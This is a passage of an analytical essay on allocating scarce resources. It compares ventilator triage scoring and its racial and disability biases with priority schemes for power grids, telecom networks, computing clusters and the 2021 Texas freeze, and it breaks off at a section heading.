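Most American plans started from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives six scores from 0 to 4, for the lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a lower chance of survival (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023, *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*). The kidney score, for instance, rises with creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

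Planners then cut the scale into priority tiers. A widely copied plan from Pennsylvania put patients with scores of 0 to 5 in the top tier, New York's went up to 7, and one from Maryland went up to 8. A patient with a score of 7 would have been in the top tier under the New York and Maryland plans but not under Pennsylvania's. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same past patients. One put 4.3 percent of admissions in the lowest tier and the other put 8.9 percent there, and the patients in the two groups were substantially different.

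The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, dropped SOFA in favour of more accurate predictors such as LAPS2, a score based largely on laboratory tests. A triage team, separate from the doctors treating the patient, adds up these points:

| What the team establishes | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital below 25 percent | 1 |
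| Risk of 25 to 49 percent | 2 |
| Risk of 50 to 75 percent | 3 |
| Risk above 75 percent | 4 |
| Doctors expect death within a year even if the patient recovers | add 4 |
| Patient is a frontline essential worker | subtract 1 |
| Patient lives in a highly deprived neighbourhood | subtract 1 |

Patients with the lowest scores go first. If two patients tie, the younger one gets the bed when the age gap is significant, and otherwise the choice is random. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers set the highest score that still qualifies for intensive care, based on how many beds are free and how many patients they expect. Nobody is excluded in advance. The team also reassesses patients already on ventilators, and can withdraw the ventilator from those who are getting much worse if others are waiting.

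The points contain several judgments that are easy to miss. The policy rejects long-term life expectancy as a criterion, but adding four points for patients expected to die within a year brings part of it back. A patient with a 10 percent risk of dying in hospital and less than a year to live scores 5. A patient with an 80 percent risk of dying in hospital who could live many years after recovery scores 4 and gets priority, although the patient who scored 5 is far more likely to leave the hospital alive.

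The policy gives the range of scores as 1 to 8, but a low-risk essential worker from a deprived neighbourhood scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If a hospital's software raised that to 1, such patients would lose the priority the policy was meant to give them.

### Lives or years of life

Suppose one patient has a 75 percent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live about 10 more years. Another has a 60 percent chance and would live about 40. If the hospital counts lives, it expects to save 0.75 of a life with the first patient and 0.60 with the second, so the first gets the ventilator. If it counts years, it expects to save 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 years with the first and 0.60 × 40 = 24 with the second, so the second gets it.

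A hospital could compromise by counting years only up to some ceiling, but no medical fact determines what that ceiling should be. With a ceiling of 5 years, the scores are 3.75 and 3, so the first patient still ranks higher. With a ceiling of 12.5 years, both score 7.5, and above that the second patient ranks higher.

These two patients tie under the Pittsburgh policy. Their risks of dying in hospital are 25 and 40 percent, so each scores 2, and the ventilator goes to the younger. Counting years would give the same result, since the younger patient is presumably the one with 40 years ahead. If the older patient's risk had been 24 percent, that patient would have scored 1 and received the ventilator.

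Pittsburgh's policy leaves out long-term life expectancy for the sake of fairness. Disability and poverty both shorten lives, so counting years would give people lower priority because of disadvantages they already have. The policy therefore treats a patient with 3 years to live the same as one with 30, even though this will save fewer years of life.

How much the choice of unit matters depends on who falls ill. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated rival protocols on 3,707 admissions of patients who needed ventilators in a New York hospital system, with one bed for every two patients. Ranking by age bands saved about 29 lives and 3,400 years of life per thousand patients. Proposed New York and Maryland protocols that ignored age saved about 13 and 9 lives, and each saved about 420 years. Ranking by age did better on both measures because younger patients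 were more likely to survive and had longer to live. But 3,400 years divided by 29 lives is about 117 years per life, which is longer than any patient could have left to live, so most of the gain in years must have come from saving younger people in place of older ones.

### Errors that fall on one group

A rule that ranks people by their chance of survival depends on accurate predictions. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested SOFA on the records of 95,549 Black and white patients in intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They calculated each patient's score around the time of admission, sorted the admissions into the tiers of the three plans, and compared the scores with which patients died in hospital.

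Black and white patients had the same median score, 4, but in the top tier of the Pennsylvania plan, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of white patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points under the other two plans. Black patients were doing better than their scores predicted. The kidney score was one source of the error, because creatinine tends to be higher in Black people than in white people whose kidneys work equally well. The clotting score erred in the opposite direction, but not by enough to cancel this.

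Miller and colleagues then found that raising the cutoff for Black patients by 2 points made the death rate the same for Black and white patients who qualified for a bed. In a severe shortage, with beds only for the top tier, the change would have qualified Black patients in another 2,601 admissions, or 15.6 percent of all admissions of Black patients.

The direction of the error is better established than its size. Equal average death rates don't guarantee that each bed goes to the patient most likely to survive. The 2,601 admissions came from the plan's second tier, where 10.9 percent of Black patients died, so a planner who cared only about saving lives might move up fewer of them. Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference in risk at equal scores narrowed but remained.

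Ashana and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. They estimated that SOFA wrongly kept 9.4 percent of Black patients out of the top tier, and that leaving out creatinine reduced the error. LAPS2 performed better, but it also overestimated how many Black patients would die, so Pittsburgh's change of predictor only partly solved the problem.

Mikell and colleagues cite one study that found SOFA consistently accurate across racial and ethnic groups. The results are compatible because a score can rank patients correctly within each group and still correspond to different risks of death in different groups. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA ranked patients about equally well within most groups, but that African American patients tended to die less often than white patients with similar scores. A scheduler that compares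 people across groups needs a score that means the same thing for all of them.

### Correcting the score

The Pittsburgh policy's one-point deduction for people from deprived neighbourhoods is a correction factor. The team enters the patient's address into an online calculator, which rates areas of about 1,500 people on a ten-point scale built from 17 measures of poverty, education, housing and the like. Patients from areas rated 8, 9 or 10 get the deduction. The policy uses neighbourhood because using race would face major legal and political barriers.

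Pittsburgh gives two reasons for the deduction. One is that the predictions are wrong for Black patients. Correcting them should save lives, so a planner who wants the greatest benefit has good reason to do it. The other is that injustice has made some people sicker, which lowers their priority even when the prediction is right. Compensating for that can lead to more deaths. A patient from a deprived area with a 45 percent risk of dying scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a patient from elsewhere with a 5 percent risk, and gets the ventilator if significantly younger. Over a hundred such choices, about 40 more people would die than if the ventilators had gone to the lower-risk patients. Pittsburgh can defend this only because fair access is a goal of its policy alongside saving lives.

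Mikell and colleagues review less drastic fixes. Hospitals could remove creatinine from SOFA, use neighbourhood disadvantage only to break ties, or reserve some beds for disadvantaged groups and rank patients separately within each group. Removing creatinine would address the error in the score directly, while reserving beds would leave the scores unchanged but reduce their effect on who gets a bed.

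### The disability complaints

In 2020 disability organisations complained about state rationing plans to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A 2010 document attached to Alabama's emergency plan allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with intellectual disabilities or dementia. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed in April to withdraw the document and not to use strict age cutoffs in future plans. Eight days later, HHS announced in *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) that Pennsylvania had removed criteria that automatically lowered people's priority because of particular disabilities. Doctors would have to assess each patient individually.

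Tennessee's revisions in June went further. *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020), by the Center for Public Representation, one of the groups behind the complaint, describes Tennessee as the first state to explicitly exclude longer-term survival as a factor and consider only whether death was imminent. Hospitals also had to adjust SOFA for disabilities. SOFA's brain score, for example, uses a coma scale that tests speech, so a patient who never speaks could lose points while fully awake. Hospitals could not take away a ventilator that a patient used in daily life.

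HHS closed the Alabama and Pennsylvania cases without finding either state liable, so these agreements don't establish which criteria break the law. HHS has since written some of the principles into a regulation, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), which took effect in July 2024. Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024) reports that the rule bars judgments about the value of a disabled person's life from crisis standards of care. The rule also bans tools that place less value on extending a person's life because that person has a disability, according to the federal Administration for Community Living. In September 2026 a federal court in Texas struck out the rule's provisions on serving disabled people in the community, as LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation*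 (2026) reports. The settlement that led to that order did not affect the rest of the rule, according to the National Health Law Program.

Some of the complaints concerned stereotypes, and a planner who wants to save the most lives should be glad to remove these, because an intellectual disability does little to predict whether someone will survive on a ventilator. The harder objection applies even when the prediction is right. *Frailty Triage* describes the worry that people in poor health are "doubly disadvantaged" when a hospital cites their poor health as a reason to treat them last. Taken to its conclusion, the objection would rule out any use of the chance of survival, which would again lead to the 60 avoidable deaths in the ventilator example. The American agreements did not go that far, and let doctors consider the immediate chance of survival.

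### The defenders' reply

Some defenders of saving the most lives argue that the revisions went too far. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support in 22 midwestern hospitals during the pandemic. They fitted a formula to data from 12 of the hospitals and tested it on the other 10. In those 10, given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA alone identified the one who died 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding age raised this to 62 percent. SOFA alone predicted that 13 percent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 percent did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14 percent, and 31 percent died.

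Ignoring age therefore gives ventilators to older patients instead of younger ones who are more likely to survive. Hermsen and colleagues add that the civil rights office's guidance on age was not binding, that no court ever tested it, and that American law allows more use of age than of race or disability. Including age also reduced the racial error, but only slightly. In the test hospitals, 12.0 percent of Black patients' episodes on life support ended in death or a move to hospice care. SOFA predicted 13.6 percent, and the new formula predicted 13.4 percent.

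The formula is SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18), so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 points of organ failure. A 78-year-old with normal organ function scores 15.6 and ranks behind an 18-year-old with a SOFA score of 15, a score the Pennsylvania plan would have put in its lowest tier. The 0.26 is the effect of age divided by the effect of SOFA, so it is larger when SOFA predicts poorly, as it did in these hospitals. The evidence that age improves predictions is good, but this weight may reflect SOFA's poor predictions as much as the risks of old age. Hermsen and colleagues call for further refinement and for tests in other kinds of crisis.

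Segal offers another defence in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, arguing that doctors ration inconsistently. They feel bound to the patient in front of them, may exaggerate that patient's illness to win a bed, and seldom tell patients that rationing has affected their care. An algorithm would apply the same criteria to everyone, and people could debate those criteria openly. Segal would not rely on one until the technology had matured. The SOFA studies give another reason for caution, because a consistent rule repeats its mistake with every patient, although that consistency also helped researchers find and measure the mistake.

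### What carries over to grids and networks

A triage team can examine a patient, but a network company mostly does not know the needs of the thousands of people a substation serves. The principle can still work for groups. *Beyond Individual Triage* applies it to an imaginary country that has extra ventilators to share among four regions. It starts by comparing how many more patients each region expects than it can treat. A region of 5.5 million people that expects 1,900 more patients than it can treat gets 36 percent of the ventilators, slightly more than a region of 10.5 million that expects 1,800 more. The planners need only a forecast of how many people will need a ventilator, but a network company would need to know how many people on each circuit a power cut would harm, and how badly.

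A partial count can mislead in the same way as SOFA. Suppose one circuit of homes in the invented town has six residents who use electric breathing equipment, four of them registered with the network company, and another circuit has five, all registered. A scheduler that protects the circuit with more registered users will cut off the one with more actual users. If poorer or more isolated people register less often, the scheduler will keep making this error at their expense, even if its calculations are correct.

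Missing data also have opposite effects in the two fields. When a SOFA measurement is missing, researchers usually enter 0, which treats the organ as healthy and moves the patient up the queue. A house with unregistered breathing equipment is more likely to be disconnected.

Ventilator protocols can rank patients by their chance of surviving with the machine because they assume that patients who don't get it will die. Most electricity users can manage for a while without power, so the benefit of supplying them is the difference between what happens with power and what happens without it. By this measure, homes with breathing equipment can come before a hospital with a good generator, even though a ranking by importance would put the hospital first.

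Power cuts can rotate between streets, whereas patients can't take three-hour turns on a ventilator. Suppose a six-hour shortage requires one of two circuits to be off at all times, and the breathing equipment on both has batteries that last four hours. Leaving the same circuit off throughout puts residents who rely on the equipment in danger for two hours. Switching after three hours puts nobody in danger, provided the batteries were full. The aim of preventing the most harm is therefore a reason to share the cuts, though not always equally. If one circuit's batteries lasted only an hour, equal turns would put its residents in danger for two hours. Leaving that circuit off for one hour and the other for five would reduce the danger to one hour, on the other circuit.

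Emanuel's instrumental value matters more in infrastructure than in a hospital. A protocol gives a nurse one point of priority for past risks or future usefulness, but most of the value of a pumping station or a phone mast comes from what it does for other users. Rhodes's objection to rewarding past service does not apply to a pump. However, a weighted sum adds up each user's loss separately, while the harm depends on which losses happen together. Cutting off the town's phone masts does more harm when the homes have also lost power and residents need to call for help. An optimiser can account for this only if somebody has first described which services depend on which.

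The disability agreements are the hardest to transfer because they require individual assessment. The Pittsburgh policy allows up to 90 minutes to assess each patient, but a relay trips far faster than that. The ban on excluding whole categories of people can still be used to check the rules that engineers write in advance. The method that exposed SOFA's bias can also be transferred. Miller and colleagues could compare scores with deaths because hospital records showed whether each patient survived and included the measurements needed to calculate a score. To test a scheduler's weights in the same way, a network company would have to match the outages on each circuit with deaths and hospital admissions among the residents it serves.

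## The view that critical services should be ranked in advance

Officials sort users into priority tiers before a shortage occurs, and the scheduler follows their list when one does. This requires little more than judgments such as putting hospitals ahead of car parks, which a network company can make even if it cannot estimate the harm of every outage.

One argument for ranking services in advance is that officials can make the decision at a calmer time. Months ahead, they can consult hospitals and water companies, hear objections and correct mistakes. In a shortage nobody has time for this, and people who know someone in the control room could get special treatment. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid operators at one point had only nine minutes to keep about 17,000 megawatts of power stations from disconnecting, which could have caused a complete blackout. These figures come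 from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets American grid standards.

Machines can also apply a ranking quickly. A relay, phone mast or server only has to compare two numbers, and the comparison always gives an answer, whereas the optimiser in the invented town found no solution once the shortage exceeded the cuts it was allowed to make. Users can also plan around a ranking. For example, the owner of a factory in the lowest tier can buy a generator. The town's least-cost rule is harder to plan around, because a $200 change in the estimated cost of an outage moved 25 megawatts of cuts from the homes to the data centre.

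Finally, a ranking can protect services that other services need. Officials can put phone masts and water pumps in a high tier without calculating how much harm their loss would do to everyone else.

### Ranking repairs and phone calls

The United States has ranked users of its telephone networks for decades. In 1988 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), which ranks circuits for repair and installation. The scarce resource is mostly repair crews' time. In its 2022 order updating the rules, *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services*, the FCC counted more than 2,000 organisations in the scheme, including military bases, federal agencies and hospitals, with about 365,000 circuits between them.

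*Telecommunications Service Priority*, a guide by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that runs the scheme, lists five grounds on which a circuit can qualify for priority. The circuit can serve national security leaders, support defence and the system that warns of an attack, support public health and safety, maintain public welfare and the economy, or be critical to protecting life and property in an emergency. The rules divide these services into two categories, emergency and essential, and assign each a priority level. For repairs, the levels run from 1, the highest, to 5. Officials can set them for three conditions: peacetime and crisis, war, and recovery after an attack.

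The organisation has to enrol each circuit before it fails. It names a contact person and, unless it is a federal body, finds a federal agency to sponsor it. It then identifies the circuits one by one, as CISA's *How to Enroll in Priority Telecommunications* explains. The programme office has up to 30 days to issue a code for each circuit, according to CISA's *Requesting TSP*. The organisation passes the codes to its phone company and must revalidate them after three years.

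Phone companies are legally required to repair circuits with codes before those of customers who paid for a guaranteed repair time, even if this breaks the guarantee. Since 2022 they have had to make these repairs "promptly", which the FCC defines as without delay. But it is hard to tell how much the codes speed up repairs. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, wanted phone companies to report repair times after disasters so that it could compare circuits with and without codes. Most of the companies and groups that commented opposed this, some arguing that reporting would divert staff from responding to the disaster, and the FCC declined to require it.

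Wireless Priority Service (WPS) ranks mobile calls. The FCC set its rules in 2000. Mobile companies can choose whether to offer it, but those that do must use its five levels:

1. Executive leadership and policymakers
2. Disaster response and military command
3. Commanders in health, public safety and the police
4. Utilities, welfare agencies and other services to the public
5. Disaster recovery

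The user enters a short code before the number, and the network puts the call ahead of ordinary ones. CISA's *Priority Services Eligibility* says carriers may use the five categories "to further triage users" when congestion is severe.

The argument that favoured nurses in ventilator plans can also support this order. A governor's decision may affect thousands of people, so the value of the governor's call goes beyond its benefit to the governor. But the levels are based on callers' jobs, not the purpose of their calls, so a policymaker asking for a briefing outranks a utility engineer trying to restart a pumping station.

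In 2022 the FCC also had to decide when a priority user may cut off another person's call. The original proposal allowed this only for voice calls at the top two levels. AT&T worried that this would imply a ban for the other three, and the FCC extended the permission to every level and to data, text and video. Only 911 calls are exempt from being cut off. But pre-emption remains optional and depends on contracts between the carriers and the government.

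WPS has grown quickly. The *WPS Fact Sheet* (2019) reported more than 155,000 users in the United States and Canada, and by 2022 the FCC counted more than 606,000 in the United States and its territories. The fact sheet also reported that more than 93 percent of WPS calls connect during emergencies. That number alone doesn't show how much the ranking helps, because many ordinary calls may have connected in the same places.

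### Why the preferences needed a law

American communications law forbids telephone companies to give some customers an unreasonable preference over others. The FCC designed TSP as an exception, so that companies could repair a hospital's line first without breaking the law. It wrote the WPS rules partly out of concern that favouring emergency officials might also count as discrimination.

When the FCC proposed updating the rules in 2020, most of the companies that commented wanted to drop them and rely on contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. CISA replied that the rules protect carriers from liability and that few would offer priority without that protection. The FCC kept the rules in its 2022 order. In effect, equal treatment was the legal default, and a public body had to justify each exception in writing. That is an advantage over a scheduler whose priorities come from a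 software default, even for people who disagree with the five levels.

### FirstNet

In 2012 Congress authorised a separate scheme called FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services. The First Responder Network Authority, a federal body, provides it with AT&T under a 25-year partnership. Its primary users are the police, fire and ambulance services, emergency call centres and emergency managers. Their phones have priority and pre-emption at all times, without the need to enter a code.

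A second group, the extended primary users, supports them. Markley's *When law enforcement needs help* lists utilities, public works departments, school security officers and some healthcare professionals. The contract between the Authority and AT&T determines which types of organisation qualify, with advice from the primary users, so the emergency services helped decide who would rank below them. The Authority reviews the organisations' documents.

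During an incident, a trained manager at a primary agency can raise extended users to the primary level, which FirstNet calls an uplift. According to Kerr's *FirstNet Uplift Request Tool Provides Support During Extreme Network Congestion*, an uplift lasts from one to 48 hours, and managers can renew it for up to 30 days or schedule it up to a year ahead. In Teton County, Wyoming, emergency manager Rich Ochs keeps lists of devices that might need an uplift and has rehearsed the procedure with the local utility. When a windstorm brought down trees and power lines, Ochs raised the priority, for 24 hours, of the devices that clean-up and repair workers needed.

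FirstNet also allows finer distinctions among primary users. According to the Wisconsin Interoperability Council's *FirstNet Priority Setting Guide for Wisconsin Public Safety Agencies* (2019), when the network is too overloaded to work properly, it drops ordinary customers first, except for 911 calls. If responders alone still overload it, it drops those in tier 4, then tier 3, tier 2 and tier 1. The council advised agencies to leave every responder in tier 4, the default, because the other tiers brought almost no benefit at the time and using them might complicate later changes. This was reasonable while few responders used the network. But if an agency never revisits the setting, a paramedic treating a patient has the same priority as a colleague at a desk.

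The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) and FirstNet do not share a priority order. T-Mobile asked the FCC to require every network, including FirstNet, to give WPS users priority based on their WPS status alone. The FCC answered that its WPS rules do not govern priority within FirstNet, which has its own legal basis. FirstNet users can add WPS, and the WPS rules then cover that feature. Otherwise, whether a health official's phone has priority over a firefighter's depends partly on which network they are using.

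### Ranking jobs in a computing cluster

Cluster schedulers use the same method. In Kubernetes, administrators assign jobs to named priority classes, each with a number, and a job with a higher number can pre-empt jobs with lower ones. An ambulance dispatch program with a high number could push out an overnight data analysis.

Organisations that share a cluster between teams often rank the teams as well as their jobs, and the two rankings can conflict. NVIDIA's *How the Scheduler Works* describes a Kubernetes scheduler for AI and other heavy computing that groups jobs into projects and ranks the projects. Higher-ranked projects go first, and a job's priority counts only against other jobs in the same project. NVIDIA warns that a low-priority job from a higher-ranked project may therefore run before a high-priority job from a lower-ranked one.

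Suppose a city puts its ambulance dispatch software in a project called "operations" and gives the software the highest job priority, but the research department's project ranks above "operations". If both projects submit jobs within their quotas and only one job fits, the scheduler runs a researcher's test before it starts the dispatch software. The person who gave the dispatch software the highest priority would have no reason to expect this.

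When an eligible job does not fit, the scheduler first tries to pack the running jobs onto fewer machines. If that fails, it takes back capacity from other projects that are using more than their entitlement, even if those projects' jobs have higher priority. It stops lower-priority jobs in the same project only if that also fails.

This design makes sense because, if priority counted across projects, each team could label all of its work urgent, and the labels would soon be meaningless. NVIDIA presents the rule as fairness between projects, but it puts the ranking of organisations ahead of the importance of a particular job. An administrator who understood this could give the dispatch software its own top-ranked project, with enough quota to run at all times.

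Administrators can also guarantee every job a minimum running time, during which the scheduler cannot stop it. This avoids wasteful restarts but can weaken the ranking. NVIDIA warns that it can seriously delay urgent jobs that need the same machines.

### The services missing from the list in Texas

Texas utilities had already ranked their users when the cold arrived in February 2021. They planned to keep hospitals, police stations and other critical users connected if they had to cut power. But many power stations in Texas burn natural gas, and much of the equipment that produces and processes the gas needs electricity. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they surveyed were not on the lists of critical users and had no other protection from deliberate power cuts.

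ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, first ordered utilities to cut power at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. By 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts, and they lasted nearly three days. Some of them hit gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations and worsened the electricity shortage. ERCOT had not foreseen this because local utilities choose which circuits to cut. The consequences reached Denton, which lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, services that any ranking would put near the top.

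Gas companies could have applied for protection, but the application form's title referred to critical loads serving power stations, and its text excluded "field services". FERC and NERC conclude that this wording could have deterred gas producers from applying, however important their facilities.

More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages. Critics of ranking cannot attribute all of this to the missing gas facilities. Freezing equipment and fuel problems caused about three-quarters of the failures at power stations across Texas and neighbouring states, and freezing was the larger cause. Gas supply problems accounted for 27.3 percent of the failures. FERC and NERC attribute 23.5 percent of the decline in gas production to loss of power in one passage and 21.5 percent in another. FERC's *Final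 Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) also uses the lower figure.

That share also includes gas facilities that lost power because the storm had damaged the lines, and the inquiry could not separate these from the ones that operators cut off. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them by 14 February, before operators began any deliberate cuts. Multiplying 27.3 percent by 23.5 percent gives a rough estimate that gas facilities without power contributed to about 6 percent of power station failures. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a gas shortage does not affect every station in proportion. The unlisted facilities worsened a disaster that would have happened anyway.

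In March 2021 the Railroad Commission, the state's gas regulator, revised the form to cover production, processing and pipelines. Senate Bill 3, which took effect on 8 June, required officials to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also required the gas and electricity regulators to write rules for designating critical gas facilities. Only a facility that has prepared to operate in severe weather can qualify, which prevents operators from reserving scarce power for a well that would freeze anyway.

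Both regulators adopted their rules on 30 November 2021. *State commissions adopt rules on gas infrastructure during emergencies* explains that the rules designate critical gas suppliers and, among them, "critical customers" that need electricity to operate. The Railroad Commission's *Notice to Oil & Gas and Pipeline Operators* (2021) introduced a form on which operators acknowledge that their facilities are critical. Previously, a facility was protected only if its owner applied, but the new rule itself defines which facilities are critical. ERCOT withdrew its old form, according to the Railroad Commission's *RRC Updates FAQ on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure Forms* (2022).

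### What happens to a ranking as supply shrinks

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine a difficulty that remains even when a ranked list is complete. They compare strict ranking with weighted shares, in which every group gets a fixed percentage of whatever is available. They call these percentages "weights", but they are different from the weights in an optimiser's sum.

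In their model a public agency has B places, for example in housing, and fewer places than applicants. Under ranking, the agency serves the first group completely, then the next, until the places run out. Everyone in the group where they run out has the same chance, and lower groups get nothing. If the first group has n₁ members and the second has n₂, a member of the second group has the chance

(B − n₁) ÷ n₂

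as long as there are enough places for the first group but not for both. Members of the first group are certain to get a place. They are therefore n₂ ÷ (B − n₁) times as likely to get one. As B falls towards n₁, the bottom of this fraction approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit.

Under weighted shares, everyone's chance is proportional to B until some group has all it needs, so halving B halves everyone's chance and keeps the ratio between any two groups the same.

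Suppose that in the invented town the hospital, waterworks and phones form the top tier, which needs 25 megawatts. The homes rank second and need 50, and the data centre ranks last and needs 25. Under the alternative rule, the top tier gets 40 percent of the supply, the homes 50 percent and the data centre 10 percent, but no group gets more than it needs. As in Moon and Guha's model, any power left over goes unused.

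| Megawatts available (invented example) | Ranking: share of need met for top tier / homes / data centre | Weighted shares: share of need met for top tier / homes / data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% / 100% / 20% | 100% / 80% / 32% |
| 76 | 100% / 100% / 4% | 100% / 76% / 30% |
| 50 | 100% / 50% / 0% | 80% / 50% / 20% |
| 25 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 40% / 25% / 10% |

With 80 megawatts, ranking meets five times as large a share of the homes' need as of the data centre's. With 76 the ratio is 25, and with 75 the data centre gets nothing. Under weighted shares the ratio is always two and a half, but in the worst case the hospital, the waterworks and the phones get only 40 percent of what they need. If a pump needs most of its power to move any water, the power it gets may be of no use to the town. Ranking is meant to produce a large disparity in a deep shortage.

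Moon and Guha are more concerned with people whom the ranking never mentions. A city may rank families above single adults, for example, when refugees make up a larger share of one group than of the other. They use shelter data from a large North American city and assume that 5 percent of the shelter population will get housing. Under a families-first ranking, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others would get it. The gap is about one percentage point, but the refugees' chance is 26 percent higher. Weighted shares of 70 percent for families and 30 percent for single adults would reduce this relative difference to 13 percent.

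In a comparison like this, the ratio has a limit. Moon and Guha summarise their result by saying that relative disparities "can become arbitrarily large" as resources become scarce, but their appendix shows that the ratio stops changing once the agency can serve only the first group. From then on, it depends only on what fraction of each population belongs to that group. If 40 percent of refugees and 20 percent of others were in families, refugees would be twice as likely to get housing however few places were left. The ratio grows without limit only when one population has no members in the first group, though it can become very large when one has only a few.

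The size of a disparity also depends on which ratio is used. Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the difference in percentage points, while people waiting for housing compare their chances with those of others. That may be true, but if people compared their chances of getting nothing, the two populations would look almost the same, at 94.5 and 95.6 percent. Moon and Guha also assume that everyone in a group has the same chance and that the agency allocates the places only once, so their model is of little use for studying power cuts that rotate between streets. The model does not measure need, so it cannot show whether a disparity is justified.

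Another result in the paper applies directly to grids and networks. When the agency adds somebody to a high-ranked group, the existing members lose nothing, because everyone in the group is still served in full. Only the group where the places run out loses places. Under weighted shares, the new member lowers the chances of everyone else in the group they join. Ranking therefore gives users in the upper groups little reason to object when the list grows, unless the top group itself runs short.

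### How supporters would repair the ranking

Supporters of ranking can answer much of this criticism by making better lists. The yearly map in Texas and the three-year expiry of TSP codes force somebody to check that the entries still make sense. Senate Bill 3 also requires load-shedding drills in summer and winter, which may expose mistakes before a real shortage. It requires utilities to tell customers how to apply for critical-care status, which should help people with medical equipment at home.

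Better lists tend to become longer, however, and each addition leaves fewer customers to share the cuts. FERC and NERC report that Texas utilities had trouble rotating the cuts in 2021, because they had to cut up to 28 percent of the state's peak demand while holding at least 25 percent in reserve for automatic relays and exempting critical users. If critical circuits carry 20 percent of demand, the remaining 55 percent must share a cut of 28 percent, so a typical customer in this group has no power about half the time. If the critical list grows to 35 percent, only 40 percent is left to share the cut, and those customers have no power 70 percent of the time.

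Texas has run into this problem. *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* (2021) reports that the new rule covered more than 19,000 gas production facilities. Within a year the Railroad Commission, the state's gas regulator, changed which facilities qualify (*Amendments Adopted to Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure*, 2022). It did so partly to concentrate on facilities that are truly critical, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Texas RRC Amends Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022). The Commission also proposed tiers within the list for use in power cuts, according to *Critical Infrastructure Center*, a page by the PBPA, an association of oil and gas producers.

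Tiers make sense for gas supply because power stations could manage without almost any single well, but losing thousands of wells at once can shut the stations down. Protecting only the facilities that are critical on their own would leave too many exposed, while a rule covering everything a hospital ultimately depends on would protect almost the whole economy. CISA's definition of essential organisations, for example, is broad enough to cover 16 sectors, including finance, chemicals and commercial facilities.

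Ranking by function instead of by organisation would keep the lists shorter. TSP does this for circuits, so a hospital can have priority for the line to its emergency department without priority for every line in the building. The revised Texas form likewise applies to individual electricity meters at gas facilities, not to whole companies. The Wisconsin guide mentions a plan to give FirstNet applications their own priority, so that video from an ambulance might go ahead of other video.

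WPS has moved the other way. Until 2022 its users had to request priority for each call, which gave them a chance to consider whether it was urgent. The FCC dropped this requirement because entering a code every time slowed people down in an emergency. The change was a practical improvement, but it lets a carrier give priority to everything a listed person does with the phone. Rankings by function can also be abused, because users have an incentive to describe their work as critical. The FCC asks the Department of Homeland Security to report each year on any serious misuse of TSP levels.

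Temporary uplift deals with needs that nobody could rank beforehand. A tow-truck driver does not normally belong above a nurse, but may when a fallen tree blocks the road to the hospital. FirstNet lets the people handling the incident make that change, within limits on who can request it and how long it lasts. The method still requires preparation, as in Teton County, and at least a few minutes to make the change. It also works only if managers use it sparingly, because uplifted phones compete with police and ambulance phones on equal terms.

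FERC and NERC report that two utilities north of Texas's main grid improvised protections for gas facilities during the 2021 freeze. They contacted gas companies and either left the facilities connected or confirmed that the facilities had their own generators before cutting power. Another utility, with many oil and gas wells in its rural area, cut power to some of them and heard no complaints.

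## The view that users should choose and pay for their own priority

A ranking works only if officials know which users are critical, and in Texas they had missed most of the gas facilities. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, proposed that users should rank themselves. A power company would offer several levels of reliability at different prices, and each customer would pick one. When supply ran short, the operator would cut off customers on the cheapest level first and work upwards. Users who expected to lose most from an outage would have the most reason to buy the top level.

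The argument for this view is that users know their own needs better than the network company does. The company cannot see whether a factory is halfway through a batch, how long a clinic's batteries will last or whether a computing job can wait until morning. An engineer who sets a weight for the factory has to guess, and the guess may stay in the software for years. A menu of priced priority levels also discourages exaggeration, because a user who claims too high a level pays for it every season.

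### A menu for the invented town

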